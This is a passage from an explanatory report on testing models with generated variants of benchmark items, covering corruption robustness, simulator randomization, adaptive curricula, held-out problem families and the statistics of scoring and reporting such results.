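where $A$ is a large sample of the alterations that the method produces. The formula uses the closest alteration instead of the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was noise.

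One study trained models with all 512 combinations of nine basic augmentation operations. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, the rank correlation between error and the augmentations' distance from the corruption was above 0.6, so models tended to make fewer errors on a corruption when their training augmentations were closer to it. The distance measure worked poorly for brightness.

If similarity explains the improvements on ImageNet-C, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a classifier with ordinary training would make about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates in percent. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the reduction in error on the new corruptions as a share of the reduction on ImageNet-C.

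| Training method | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
| AutoAugment (a searched-for mix of operations) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (copies in other visual styles) | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in random patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

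Patch Gaussian and AugMix looked equally good on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian was barely better than ordinary training, while AugMix kept more than half of its advantage. Methods that produce a wider variety of images generally kept more of their advantage, probably because their images are more likely to include something similar to a new corruption.

The new corruptions don't seem to be harder in general, since five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent increase in errors. But the result depends on which corruptions are in the set. Without two of the ten corruptions, the error rates for AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would both have been about 57%, almost the same as with ordinary training.

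### Randomizing a simulator

Robots often learn in simulation, where mistakes do little harm, but a simulator never matches the real world exactly. Domain randomization varies properties of the simulator, such as friction, lighting and object size, during training so that the real world is more likely to fall within the range the robot has learned to handle.

In uniform randomization, developers set a range for each property, and the program draws every value in it with equal probability. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, points out that the ranges are arbitrary assumptions about the world and that useful combinations become rare as the number of properties grows. If ten independent properties must all have suitable values, and each has a one-in-five chance of having one, a useful combination comes up about once in ten million draws.

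Guided randomization uses evidence to choose the values. For example, developers can measure the friction of the real robot's fingers and centre the range on the measurement, or draw more often from values at which the robot still fails. Automatic randomization makes the simulated environments harder as the robot improves. For instance, a range of object sizes can start narrow and widen whenever the robot handles the current extremes reliably.

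In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used automatic randomization to train a model entirely in simulation. The model then solved a Rubik's cube with a real five-fingered robot hand. They also report signs that models with a memory adapted during a run to that run's conditions. The real hand was not one of the simulated environments, so this is better evidence of generalization than success in new simulated environments would be. But the hand performed one task on equipment the team had designed for it, so the result doesn't show how well the model would handle other tasks.

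### Curricula that follow the learner

A generator can also choose the whole layout of each level based on the agent's performance. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while training agents to cross them. It can change the types of obstacle and their difficulty. Agents can build on solutions to earlier courses to solve harder ones, which they might not solve from scratch.

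A program that only tries to make an agent fail can do so by building impossible levels, which teach nothing. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid this with a method called PAIRED. It trains a level designer and two players, the protagonist and the antagonist. The designer's reward is an estimate of regret, meaning how far the protagonist falls short of the best possible result:

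$$\text{regret}(l)\approx R_{\text{antagonist}}(l)-R_{\text{protagonist}}(l),$$

where $R(l)$ is a player's return on level $l$. Suppose both players score 0 on an impossible maze and 10 on an easy one, while on a third maze the antagonist scores 8 and the protagonist 3. The regret is 0 for the first two mazes and 5 for the third. The designer therefore earns the most from levels that are possible but that the protagonist can't yet handle. As the protagonist learns to solve them, the designer has to find harder ones. Dennis and colleagues report that their agents did better in difficult new environments than agents trained with domain randomization.

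The antagonist is only a substitute for a perfect player, so PAIRED can fail. In a car-racing game, Jiang found that it often exploited differences between the two players and produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Prioritized level replay instead generates levels at random and returns to the ones from which the agent still has most to learn. On the easy setting of Procgen, it significantly reduced the generalization gap on 7 of 16 games compared with uniform sampling. A later version selected racing tracks for training that looked more like real circuits than purely random tracks did.

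A curriculum is still limited to levels its generator can build. The Frogs agents failed on human-designed levels, which shows that a fair test needs levels from another source, such as real circuits for a racing agent.

### Generated problems for language models

Developers also use question generators to train language models by reinforcement learning. The model answers a generated problem and a program checks the answer, so no person has to label anything. Training then makes accepted answers more likely. Reasoning Gym and *RLVE* both serve this purpose.

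For such a model, transfer has several levels. Suppose it has trained on listing the numbers of a grid in spiral order:

| Test after training | What a higher score could mean |
|---|---|
| New grids, also in spiral order | The model has learned this procedure |
| Rotating a grid | It has become better at handling grids |
| Shortest routes through a network | It has become better at following algorithms |
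| Word problems written by people | It has become better at reasoning in general |

Even a gain in the last row needs a control. Training with an automatic checker also teaches a model to put its answer where the checker can read it, so a model that used to lose points for unreadable answers can score higher without reasoning any better. One control is a copy of the model trained for the same number of steps on trivial problems with the same answer format. If both copies improve equally on the word problems, the content of the harder training problems made no difference.

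Transfer may also vary by subject. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, ordinary training on reworded test items also improved scores on a second benchmark in programming, but not in reasoning. Reinforcement learning could behave differently, but this result is a good reason to measure transfer separately for each subject.

### Holding out whole families

Once developers have trained a model on a family of variants, such as those from one generator or one type of corruption, new variants from that family measure how well the model fits it. To test for wider generalization, evaluators need to keep whole families out of training.

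Evaluators first have to decide what counts as one family. Mintun and colleagues found that Patch Gaussian resembles glass blur, because glass blur moves pixels at random and so looks like noise. Someone who trained on noise and held out the blur group would therefore be testing on partly familiar damage. The paper's distance measure can help find such overlaps in images. For written problems, evaluators can group items by the steps needed to solve them. The duck problem and a problem about selling leftover apples belong to the same family if both take two subtractions and a multiplication.

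The next step is to train without one family and compare the result with two other models, one trained on every family and one trained on none. Suppose the families are noise, blur, weather and digital damage, and noise is the one left out:

| Families used in training | Error on noisy images |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Blur, weather and digital | 55% |
| All four | 40% |

In this example, training on everything lowered the error by 20 points, but training on everything except noise lowered it by only 5. The evaluator can then leave out each of the other families in turn, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky choice of family. This takes a separate training run for every family, so for large models it may be practical only with a smaller version of the model.

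The held-out families should be about as hard for the untrained model as those used in training, as in Mintun and colleagues' matched corruptions. Otherwise, a difference in difficulty will look like a failure to generalize.

Developers who compare training methods need to split the variants further, because choosing the method that does best on a held-out family also fits the method to that family. Mintun and colleagues recommend using one set of transformations for training, another for choosing between methods and a third for the final test. They warn that the four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C for tuning are too similar to the tested ones to be used for choosing between methods.

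Outside evaluators usually can't control or find out what a model is trained on, so it is safest for them to assume that developers may have trained on any published generator. Evaluators can write a new generator after the model's release, with problems that require different steps, and keep its code private. If they later publish the code, they will need another family of problems to test the next model.

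## Scoring and reporting results on variants

A test with variants produces a grid of results, with a row for each source item and a column for each kind of variant. Evaluators can summarize this grid in several ways, and the summaries can differ widely. A model tends to pass or fail variants of the same item together, so an evaluator who treats them as independent items will report too small a margin of error.

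### Five scores from one table

Suppose a model answers four word problems and three variants of each:

| Source item | Original | Paraphrase | Typing errors | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ducks | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Kiwis | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Phone call | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Loaves | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| *Accuracy* | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |

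These results give five different scores:

| Score | Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over variants | 8 of 12 right | 67% | Accuracy if every variant is equally likely to come up |
| Drop from the source items | 75% − 67% | 8 points | The average cost of changing the items |
| Worst case | Lowest column, new numbers | 50% | Accuracy under the most damaging of the tested changes |
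| Every variant right | 1 of 4 source items | 25% | How often the model succeeds whatever the version |
| Spread | 75% − 50% | 25 points | How much the result depends on the choice of variant |

The drop can understate how many results changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Here, three variants turned a right answer into a wrong one and two did the opposite, so five of the 12 results changed but the score fell by only 8 points.

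"Worst case" can also mean the worst variant of each item instead of the worst column. If answers are either right or wrong, the score is the same 25% as the share of items with every variant right. Like the consistency score for contrast sets, this share falls as the number of variants grows. Evaluators should therefore choose their main score before seeing the results and report the number of variants with it.

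For variants with severity levels, Golsefid adds the collapse point, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's baseline. GPT-4o-mini's collapse point was level 1 with irrelevant sentences and level 3 with padding. The measure is easy to read but sensitive to chance, because a few answers can move a model across the threshold, and Golsefid's test averages only 128 items per combination of family and level.

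### Why ten variants are not ten items

A model that solves one version of the duck problem will probably solve the next one too, so a tenth version adds little information. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results are within one source item. It is 0 if results on two variants of an item are no more alike than results on unrelated items, and 1 if all variants of an item give the same result. With an accuracy of 80% and a ρ of 0.6, a model has a 92% chance of getting a variant right if it got another variant of that item right, and a 32% chance if it got the other one wrong.

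With $k$ source items and $m$ variants of each, the design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the variance of the average. Dividing the number of variants by it gives the effective sample size:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For 100 source items with 10 variants each and a correlation of 0.6 between scores on variants of the same item, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the 1,000 variants give about as much information as 156 independent items. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/156) = 3.2 percentage points. Treating all 1,000 variants as independent would give only 1.3 points. The table compares this design with others at the same accuracy and correlation.

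| Source items | Variants of each | Effective sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 156 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 50 | 164 | 3.1 points |
| 500 | 2 | 625 | 1.6 points |

Going from 10 variants per source item to 50, the number in GSM-Symbolic, barely reduces the standard error. Even with unlimited variants, 100 source items would give no more precision than 100/0.6 = 167 independent ones. The last design has 1,000 variants in total, like the second, but half the standard error. However, it requires finding or writing 400 more source items.

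The correlation is rarely known in advance, but clustered standard errors account for it automatically. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for any benchmark with groups of related questions. If $s_{ic}$ is the score on variant $i$ of source item $c$ and $\bar s$ is the mean over all $n$ variants, the clustered standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{ic}-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

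The formula adds up the deviations within each source item, then squares the sum. If a model fails every variant of an item, the deviations all have the same sign, so the squared sum is large. If it passes some variants and fails others, the deviations partly cancel out.

One of Miller's examples is MGSM, which has 250 grade-school maths problems, each translated into ten languages, so the translations of a problem are variants of each other. On results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 when he treated all 2,500 questions as independent. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on translations of the same problem. For DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

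Another method is to draw many random samples of source items, each with all its variants, and see how much the average varies between samples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method for paraphrases. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, can do these calculations.

The right margin of error also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from NIST, the US standards institute, proposes explicit statistical models for benchmark results. NIST's summary of the guide, *New Report*, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar questions.

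With 100 source items and 10 variants of each, the standard error of generalized accuracy is 3.2 points. If the evaluator cares only about those 100 items, the choice of items adds no uncertainty, and the standard error for new variants of them is about 0.8 points. The 1.3-point figure is wrong for both purposes.

### Comparing each original with its variant

An original and its variant usually have much the same difficulty, so a comparison of each pair is more precise than a comparison of two separate averages. McNemar's test, which Kostić and colleagues used on their rewritten questions, applies when each source item has one variant. With $b$ for the number of pairs that went from right to wrong and $c$ for those that went from wrong to right, the test statistic is

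$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

If the change has no effect on accuracy, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Suppose a model gets 85% of 500 originals right and 81% of their paraphrases, with 40 pairs going from right to wrong and 20 going the other way. The statistic is (40 − 20)²/(40 + 20) = 6.7, and chance would produce a value at least this large about 1% of the time. The standard error of the 4-point drop is 1.5 points. Treating the two sets as unrelated would raise the standard error to 2.4 points, and the same drop would not be statistically significant.

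McNemar's test is unsuitable for 100 source items with 10 variants each, because it would count every original ten times. The evaluator can instead subtract the average score of each item's variants from the original's score, and calculate the standard error from the 100 differences. The same problem arises with related scoring criteria, such as AMEGA's 1,337 criteria for only 20 clinical cases. Kostić and colleagues report McNemar results for AMEGA but don't explain what they paired. If they paired individual criteria, the test overstated the evidence.

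Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some answers change even when the question stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. For variants, the evaluator can run the original questions twice. If 50 of 500 results change between those runs, 60 changes after paraphrasing don't indicate unusual sensitivity to wording, though a clear imbalance between losses and gains still would.

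A nonsignificant result may only mean that the test was too small. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a given difference. If 12% of results change, as in the example, an evaluator needs about 1,000 source items to detect a 3-point drop four times out of five. With 100 source items and one variant of each, the smallest drop an evaluator could detect at that rate is about 10 points.

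### A theory of capability

A drop from the original is hard to interpret if the original's wording was an arbitrary choice. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper first released in 2025, argue that evaluators should state what they mean by capability before they infer it from a score. In the simplest of their models, the result on item $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\theta_i+s(x_i)+\epsilon_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's capability on the item, $s(x_i)$ is the effect of the particular phrasing $x_i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is random error. With only one phrasing, nobody can separate the first two terms. Adding more items may not help, since the same people usually write all of them in a similar style, so the effects of phrasing may not cancel out.

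Jo and Wilson therefore compare each original with the average over many phrasings:

$$D_i=\phi_i^{\text{orig}}-\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}\phi_{ij}.$$

One study tested seven small open models on eight tasks, such as deciding which of two words rhymes with a third, with 20 phrasings of each question. Scores on the original phrasing differed from scores on the others by as much as 15 points in either direction. On the rhyming task, one Llama model did worse on the original phrasing than on the others, while a Qwen model and a Gemma model did better. Memorizing the original questions would normally raise the score on them, so it doesn't explain the Llama result. A more likely reason is that the original wording suited some models better than others.

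The wider set of phrasings also changed some model rankings. On the original questions about cause and effect, a smaller Qwen model beat the largest one, and the smaller of two Gemma models beat the larger. Averaging over phrasings reversed both results, as one would expect from the models' sizes. The task has only 146 questions, so chance may have contributed. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini showed discrepancies of up to about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger ones on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

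Jo and Wilson also report that performance on a single question typically varied by 10 to 50 points between phrasings. This is weaker evidence of sensitivity to wording, because they seem to have sampled only one answer per phrasing. A model with an 80% chance of success on every phrasing would vary by 32 points on this measure, even though the wording made no difference.

At least one of the paper's examples is faulty. The original asks whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare", but the variant offers "bear" and "wear", both of which rhyme with it. This may be only a misprint, but if the tested item had the same error, some correct answers would have been marked wrong.

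Average accuracy is based on only one theory of capability. Item response theory, which many school tests use, estimates ability from the difficulty of the questions a person or model gets right. In Jo and Wilson's results, one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a higher estimated ability on the one with harder questions. The two methods mostly ranked the models in the same order. Neither method is correct in general, so Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to publish an Evaluation Card that states what a higher score means, what skills the questions require, which sources of variation the evaluator averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under other theories of capability.

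### Which variants an average should represent

Jo and Wilson's model assumes that the effects of phrasing average out to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question. Nobody knows the distribution of those phrasings, so nobody can sample from it. A set of 20 rewordings from a language model reflects how that model tends to phrase questions, and people typing on a phone may write quite differently.

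The choice can decide which of two models looks better:

| Model | Clean questions | Questions with typing errors | Equal weights | 10% with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 75% | 87% |
| B | 84% | 78% | 81% | 83% |

Model A is better if fewer than a quarter of the questions have typing errors, and model B is better otherwise. An evaluator who knows the intended use can base the weight of each family of variants on a sample of real questions. If the use is unknown, the evaluator can report a separate score for each family so that readers can apply their own weights. Mean corruption error involves a similar choice, because it weights every corruption type equally. A set filtered against a model represents only the items that remain, and rankings on such sets can be unstable.

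Some variants shouldn't be averaged together. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires that averaged variants measure the same thing, with the same task, content, answer format and scoring. A word problem with an extra step fails this requirement because it is a harder task.

Golsefid's pooled results for all seven families could mislead readers into thinking that heavy stress caused o4-mini's accuracy to fall from 98% on the originals to 65% at level 5. Most of that drop comes from the questions with impossible premises, which are at level 5 only because they come last in an unordered list. Putting them at level 1 would have moved the drop to the other end of the graph.

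The average also depends on any wording that all the items share, such as the instruction before each question. More items don't reduce this source of error. With $N$ items and $V$ versions of the instruction, a simplified form of Messing's formula for the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{NV}.$$

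If accuracy varies between instructions with a standard deviation of 2 points, a test with one instruction has an uncertainty of at least 2 points, no matter how many items it has. Averaging over four instructions reduces that minimum to 1 point.

The relative sizes of these terms differ between benchmarks. On MMLU, Messing found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for only 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. In that case, it makes sense to add questions first, and prompts only once no more questions are available. On a safety benchmark where language models graded the answers, the choice of grader mattered most. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find the largest source of error.

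Jo and Wilson suggest using at least three phrasings per question and spending the rest of the budget on more questions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), which concerns the instruction given to a grading model, warns that three phrasings give only an imprecise estimate of how much wording matters. The two points are compatible because three separate phrasings for each of 500 questions give 1,500 examples of the effect of wording, while three versions of an instruction shared by all the questions give only three. If a finished product will always use one fixed instruction, its developer should test that instruction, since an average over other instructions doesn't describe the product.

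### What to publish

Reporting standards are still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on a draft guide in early 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. A post from the Canadian government, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, notes that disclosure norms vary between developers, government agencies and independent researchers. For a test with variants, readers need at least the following:

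| Item | What to include | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Code or prompts, model version, ranges of values | To make new variants and look for missing cases |
| Validity checks | Each check, how many candidates it rejected, and the faults people found among accepted variants | To separate model errors from faulty items |
| Severity scale | How the evaluator measured each level, with accuracy per level | To compare results from different tests |
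| Adversary models | Names, versions, and how many had to fail an item | To spot tested models that the selection puts at a disadvantage |
| Human performance | Scores on originals and variants, and who the people were | To see whether the variants are harder |
| Sample and uncertainty | Numbers of source items and variants, with clustered standard errors | To judge whether a difference could be chance |

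Golsefid's study is a good model for much of this because she released the code, prompts, thresholds, generated items and rejection count, though she didn't include human performance. The fault rate matters because, if each item has one variant and 3% of the accepted variants are faulty, the faults could account for up to three points of a 4-point drop. Reports should give separate rejection counts for each family and severity level to show where the checks removed the most items.

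A short results statement can include most of the statistics. For the earlier example, it might read: "The model answered 85% of 500 source items and 81% of their paraphrases correctly (one paraphrase each), a drop of 4 points with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 7." If an evaluator tried several sets of variants, the report should include all of them, because otherwise a developer could publish only the most flattering set.

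The random seeds for the current test should stay private, even if the generator is public. They should be long random numbers, because a developer can generate every test from seeds 1 to 1,000. Secrecy doesn't help if the generator can make only a few thousand different items, like the duck program. The evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the seeds in advance to prove that they didn't change after the results came in. A hash is a short code that doesn't reveal the seeds but lets anyone check them once they are public.

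Other researchers can't reproduce a result from private seeds, so the evaluator should also release a public set from the same generator. Reporting scores on both sets also helps detect contamination. The evaluator can release the private seeds when a new test replaces the old one. Alternatively, an independent body can hold the test items. NIST started a program of this kind in July 2026. Developers submit their models and have no access to the test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.
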